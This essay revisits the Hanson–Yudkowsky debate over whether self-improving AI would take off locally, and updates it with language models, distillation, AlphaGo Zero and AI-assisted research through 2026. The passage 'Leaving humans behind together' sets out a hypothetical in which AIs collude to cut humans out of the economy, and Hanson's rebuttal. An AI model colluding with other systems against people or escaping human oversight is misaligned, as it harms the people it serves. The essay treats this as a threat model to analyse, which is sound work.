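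Yudkowsky's more dramatic example was a world in which computers double in speed every 18 months and the engineers who design them are themselves programs running on the latest chips. After the first doubling the engineers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months, the one after that takes four and a half, and so on. The intervals add up to three years, and the solution to the equation, dy/dt = e^y, reaches infinity in a finite time. He didn't expect this to happen, since physics limits how fast computers can get, but he wanted to show that running on computers is very different from using them. He guessed that if Intel's human engineers had computers from ten years in the future, the doubling time would fall only from 18 months to about 17.

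Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI would most likely either stall or explode, because growth at a pace humans could follow would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) illustrates such a threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction kept growing. By the same arithmetic, if each improvement to an AI leads to 0.9994 others on average, a single improvement sets off about 1,670 in total before the process dies out. At 1.0006, the process can continue indefinitely.

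But being above the threshold doesn't determine the speed of growth. Fermi's reactor took two minutes to double its output because some of the neutrons came out late. Yudkowsky notes that with the same multiplication factor and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Likewise, dy/dt = Ay gives exponential growth for any positive A, and the doubling time could be a week or a century. Yudkowsky therefore needs another reason to expect a week. He offered the speed of computers and the ease of adding more of them, which are plausible reasons for fast growth but aren't enough to calculate a doubling time.

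Hanson found the mathematics unpersuasive because it left out nearly everything economists include in even simple growth models. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed one another up while others slow them down, and the result is usually exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone who picks two factors that help each other and ignores diminishing returns can get a curve that goes to infinity.

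His other reply, from 2014, was that feedback gives a project little advantage if it works nearly as well for everyone else. If a project's capacity and the world's both double every month, a project that starts with a millionth of the world's capacity still has a millionth a year later.

This reply works for exponential growth, but faster growth can turn a small lead into an enormous one. Suppose two rivals each follow dy/dt = y², share nothing, and start 1% apart. When the leader's curve reaches infinity, the other has grown only about a hundredfold. But if everyone outside a small project pools their progress, the pool starts far ahead of the project, and the same equation widens its lead. So even if Yudkowsky is right about the equations, whether the takeoff is local depends on how much the others share.

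### Could different AIs trade what they know?

Yudkowsky expected AI systems to share very little. In 2008, people building a chess program or a data-mining tool could get raw data, such as a database of past games, but they couldn't buy ready-made content and plug it in. Their program had to do its own learning. He argued that even two AIs running identical code would form their own concepts after seeing the same apple, and would need a special language to exchange them. The barrier would be far higher between different architectures, and it would apply to improvements in code as well as to content. He thought AIs clever enough to overcome it could do AI research themselves, and he expected the takeoff to have started by then.

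He also doubted that the world would fill with specialised AIs that each did one human job well and traded with one another. Tasks such as biology research draw on many parts of a mind at once, so he thought an AI that could do only biology research was as unlikely as an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs.

Hanson thought Yudkowsky was wrong to judge AI development by its visionaries, who always work on incompatible designs. Commercial software developers try much harder to follow standards and share sources. New technologies usually start in many forms, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, and then converge on a few that work. People who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that share their improvements. Hanson called the idea of creating human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture "pure fantasy," because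 an AI would also need to inherit large amounts of existing human content.

Yudkowsky described the AI research of 2008 accurately, but research prototypes are a poor guide to what an industry will do once it has customers. Projects can also share much without exchanging the contents of their AIs, by publishing papers, selling tools or hiring one another's staff. Yudkowsky granted that sufficiently sophisticated AIs could trade some abstract insights. This weakens his argument, because a rival can copy a compact and powerful idea after hearing it described. A mass of small details is harder to copy, but also harder for one project to produce. A local takeoff is therefore most plausible if a project finds a compact insight and finishes using it before anyone else learns what it is.

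### Leaving humans behind together

Yudkowsky had another objection that would apply even if Hanson were right about locality. He wrote that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't race ahead of each other than that they won't collectively race ahead of humans. AIs might trade improvements among themselves, but nobody could install those improvements in a biological brain. Humans would be "like a country that no one can invest in". Economists usually expect even the least productive worker to have something worth trading, but Yudkowsky pointed out that training, supervising and checking people also takes resources. AIs that think thousands of times faster might not find human help worth the wait. If they had no built-in concern for people, he thought, they would all gain by cutting humans out of the system and could easily agree to do so.

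Hanson answered that it would be far from easy. Large groups cooperate through institutions such as property rights, and AIs would need these to keep the peace among themselves. Killing or robbing humans would threaten the same institutions that protect each AI from the others. He also asked why AIs not specially designed to be friendly should be completely selfish. Developers would want AIs that cooperate, and the law could require developers to insure against harm their AIs might do, as it could for owners of pit bulls.

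This explains why AIs would want property rights for one another, but not why those rights would have to include humans. In the nineteenth century the United States protected its settlers' property while taking land from Native Americans, and its courts and markets survived. Hanson's answer would be stronger if AIs couldn't tell which of them might be excluded next, because each would then have a reason to object when the others excluded humans. But if all the AIs could easily tell AIs from humans, excluding humans might not make any AI feel less safe.

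## How the dispute looks after the AI systems built since

### What each man got right and wrong

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these neural networks to predict the next piece of text, using a large share of what people have written, and then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. But most of a model's knowledge, whether of law, chemistry or cooking, comes from the prediction training, which is a single, fairly simple learning method.

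Hanson was right in 2008 that AI would have to inherit much of what people had already worked out rather than start from raw data. Writers have already sorted the world into concepts, explanations and instructions, so text isn't raw data in the way that footage from a street camera is. But he expected AIs to get this content from shared databases such as Cyc and from components that firms sell to one another. Instead, a general learner picked up nearly all of it from ordinary writing. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a forum post comparing the two men's predictions, sides with Yudkowsky on Cyc.

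Hanson's 2014 guess that software might rival human abilities "in centuries" looks far too slow. In the same Overcoming Bias post, he wrote that people were bad at making software that makes more software. Twelve years later, AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, according to Decrypt (October 2026). AI systems still have more trouble with messy work than with clean work, but that gap is no reason to expect a wait of centuries. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes attempts to measure the gap with simulated vending machines, a group of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff and suppliers. It lists the gap among the biggest open questions in forecasting human-level AI.

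Yudkowsky made mistakes too. In December 2008 he recalled firmly telling an enthusiast that he wasn't using neural networks in his own work, and that not knowing how they solved a problem couldn't be what made them good at it. The second point is true, but language models work even though researchers still can't explain most of what they do. He had also expected the decisive progress to come from a few deep insights into thinking, but progress in language models has come more from a simple training method, a lot of text and enormous computing power.

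Yudkowsky's forecast that AIs would need a special language to trade what they had learned did especially badly, because ordinary text is good enough for language models. In distillation, developers collect a stronger model's answers and train another model on them. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November 2026 that an unnamed US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Yudkowsky still has a point about what is inside the models, since nobody can copy a few parameters from one company's model into an unrelated one and expect it to gain a skill.

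### AlphaGo Zero

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued about neural networks in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat professional players at the board game Go. Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that progress in Go confirmed his predictions. Hanson answered that a Go program is like one firm's product, which a small, secretive team can sometimes improve a lot at once. Human-level AI, he argued, would need a range of abilities more like a whole nation's, and a nation's growth is steady because it combines the work of many firms. He asked anyone who thought AI was different to build a dataset of software projects and show that some AI innovations were unusually large and general.

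In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned from the games of human experts and used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and no human games, and became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took this as evidence for his side. On Hanson's view, as he understood it, accumulated human knowledge was supposed to prevent rapid gains, yet DeepMind had discarded centuries of Go knowledge and got a better player. He added that DeepMind hadn't needed a market of component suppliers, and that Go programs had gone from no threat to professionals to far beyond them in about two years, even without recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky admitted that progress had been faster than even he expected, and that he had lost money betting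 against it.

Hanson replied that computer science has produced many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Together they had come nowhere near human-level AI, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool. Most real software combines simple tools in such complicated ways that managing the complexity is the main difficulty. He thought a local takeoff would require some team to find the last tool, after which a few obvious combinations could do nearly every job in the economy. He doubted that any such tool existed, but granted that neither view was easy to disprove.

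Counting tools this way misses the gains from simpler designs. As a commenter pointed out, AlphaGo Zero had replaced a complicated combination of parts with a simpler design and played better as a result. Hanson's objection that Go is narrow was stronger. Its rules are exact, both players see the whole board, and a program can play itself millions of times without harming anyone. None of this is true of running a hospital. But language models have since simplified much broader areas of software. Translating, summarising and answering questions used to take separate programs, and one model now does all three.

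On a podcast with Sam Harris, Yudkowsky asked what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". Hanson replied in 2018 that one big advance shouldn't change estimates much, just as one big earthquake shouldn't change estimates of how large earthquakes usually are, but that two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed a test based on citations, which are distributed in nearly the same way in most fields. If AI research advances in bigger jumps than other fields do, a few AI papers should receive an unusually large share of the citations. This test could easily miss a real difference, because the best paper in a slow field may still get most of that field's citations. Hanson considered that possibility and thought it unlikely.

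Hans Gundlach and colleagues later produced something closer to the dataset Hanson had asked for. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made AI training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach's team tested individual innovations and reviewed other research, but this explained less than a hundredfold gain. They then compared designs at different scales and could account for a factor of 6,930. Most of that came from a single change, the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models.

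The transformer is a serious problem for Hanson's claim about improvement, because it is an architectural insight that helps with a huge range of tasks. His point that old methods often have to wait for cheap hardware holds up better, since the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing power. The discovery also didn't lead to a local takeoff. Researchers at Google published the design in 2017, and another company, OpenAI, released ChatGPT five years later.

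### One score for many abilities

The claim about the word "intelligence" is easier to test on AI models than on people, because developers can change one ingredient and measure the result. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed how nearly eighty models scored on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The weighted average of the scores that varied most between models accounted for about 80% of the variance, compared with the 40 to 50% that is common in human tests. In 2025 Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI did a similar analysis of newer models and also found a large general component. He called the next largest component "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models, and found that models with a lot of it were good at long tasks that involve using tools but weaker at vision and mathematics.

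The common factor alone is no better evidence of a single cause than g is in people. But Ruan and his colleagues also found that within a family of similar models, general ability rose steadily with the computing power that developers used in training. Hanson told Hanania in 2023 that some abstractions have no "knob" that people can turn, and questioned whether intelligence has one. Developers of language models can raise general ability fairly reliably by using more computing power in training.

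Hanson could answer that more training improves many abilities at once in the way a bigger budget improves many parts of a company, by buying more of everything. Any developer with enough money can also train its systems more. So this broad improvement weakens his claim that "intelligence" refers to many specific tools more than it weakens his case against a local takeoff.

AI models' abilities are still uneven. For *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues assembled 544 questions that people find easy, based on questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. The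 exam probably exaggerates the unevenness, because the researchers started from known failures. Even so, better reasoning doesn't improve everything equally, which fits Hanson's view that abilities are partly separate.

### What the networks contain

In his reply about AlphaGo Zero, Hanson said the best evidence on whether broad, capable systems need complexity would be how complex they turn out to be. Language models are extremely complex, but people didn't write most of that complexity. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, needs only about 500 lines of code to run, while the parameters of its largest version fill 140 gigabytes.

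Some of what those parameters do looks like a collection of narrow tricks. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined how several language models do simple sums. They found that the models use separate neurons that each recognise a pattern, rather than a general method like the one children learn at school. One neuron might respond when the answer lies between 150 and 180, and together the neurons narrow down the answer. The models needed only about 1.5% of the neurons in each layer to do this.

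Other parts are more general. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic reported that asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in different languages activated the same internal features for smallness and for opposites. The proportion of features the model shared between languages was more than twice that of a smaller model, so it can use what it learned in one language when it answers in another.

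Training on one subject sometimes helps with others. Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues found in *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024) that adding computer code to the training text raised scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2%. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 models that had further training in reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics hadn't carried the gains over to other subjects, though the training method made a difference. When the researchers trained one model on mathematics alone, rewarding correct answers preserved or improved its other skills, while having it imitate worked solutions often damaged them.

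Hanson's claim about what intelligence is made of holds up fairly well. A trained model contains an enormous amount of content, much of it specific, though some parts are more general than he suggested. His claim about how intelligence improves holds up less well, because nobody has to build those parts one at a time. A developer who finds a better training method can use it to produce better versions of nearly all of them.

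### Hanson's response to language models

In *Foom Update* (May 2022), Hanson granted that relatively simple architectures had performed impressively on a wide range of tasks. He also accepted that architecture seemed to matter substantially, though not obviously more than in earlier AI. He still thought a local takeoff was unlikely, because the new systems did "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement" and the best ones weren't much better than the second and third best.

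ChatGPT didn't change Hanson's mind either. In March 2023 he wrote that even if models trained to predict text came to match people, that wouldn't be enough for a takeoff. A system would also have to be very good at designing and testing new architectures, and even then it might fail. That month he told Hanania that the chance of a fast takeoff ending the world was below 1%.

In the same interview he argued that most firms had too little data for modern AI and would often do better with simple statistics. This was reasonable advice for a firm that had to train its own model, but a firm can use a language model without its own dataset because the developer has already trained it on other people's writing.

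In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson put his median date for human-level AI at roughly 2150 and was "pretty sure" it wouldn't come within thirty years. He had left physics for AI in 1983 after reading about dramatic demonstrations, and his disappointment convinced him that people are bad at judging how far away human-level AI is. He preferred to track how much of the world's income goes to AI compared with human workers. AI's share is still small, but it can lag far behind ability, because a program that does a day's skilled work for a few dollars adds very little to the total.

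Hanson also thought that brain emulation, a computer copy of a particular person's brain, was slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first. In a 2026 interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he still gave emulation a "substantial chance" of being first. This fits his view of minds, because an emulation would copy all of a brain's content at once and wouldn't require a theory of intelligence. In recent years, because he thinks human culture has stopped adapting well, he has come to fear that the age of emulations will arrive later than he had hoped. This concern has little to do with progress in AI.

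### Fast progress and the distance between projects

Hanson's remark that the best systems are only slightly ahead still holds. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released on 9 November, scored 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks, beating the record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point lead equalled roughly four months of progress. On 17 November Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record.

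The best downloadable models were some months behind. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, first among them. A handful of companies train the strongest models, and each model covers a huge range of tasks. This doesn't look like one project leaving everyone else behind, but it doesn't look much like Hanson's broad market of specialised suppliers either.

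Hanson's 2022 remarks on self-improvement are out of date. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company based the estimate on its own models' ratings, so the exact share is uncertain, but the increase is very large.

Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of its progress. In October, according to Decrypt, it said that AI had not significantly sped up its work and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It credited one new model's unusually good results to more computing power and organisational investment. But The News International (November 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. These statements are hard to reconcile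 fully. AI might be doing much more of the work while experiments and computing power still limit the overall pace, but that wouldn't explain why the company gave different reasons for its gains.

Even if AI is speeding up AI research a lot, one company won't necessarily pull ahead, because its competitors have similar tools. But faster progress makes a given delay matter more. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a company four months behind trails by about five points. If progress were ten times as fast, the same delay would leave it about 47 points behind. To stay within five points, it would have to cut the delay to about twelve days. Distillation might not help it in time, because outsiders can't collect answers from a model that its developer hasn't released yet.

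In the 2026 interview Hanson again compared AI with earlier transitions. He guessed that perhaps 10% of early humans belonged to the groups that took off, and that about half of the first farmers in a new area were locals who had taken up farming. Industry began in northern Europe and then drew in much of the rest of the world. Given this history, he found it crazy to expect that only six people out of eight billion would benefit from the next transition. But people had many years to take up farming by copying their neighbours, and companies that are behind in AI may have much less time to copy the leader. A few months' lead could be enough if the leader's AI can do most of the research.
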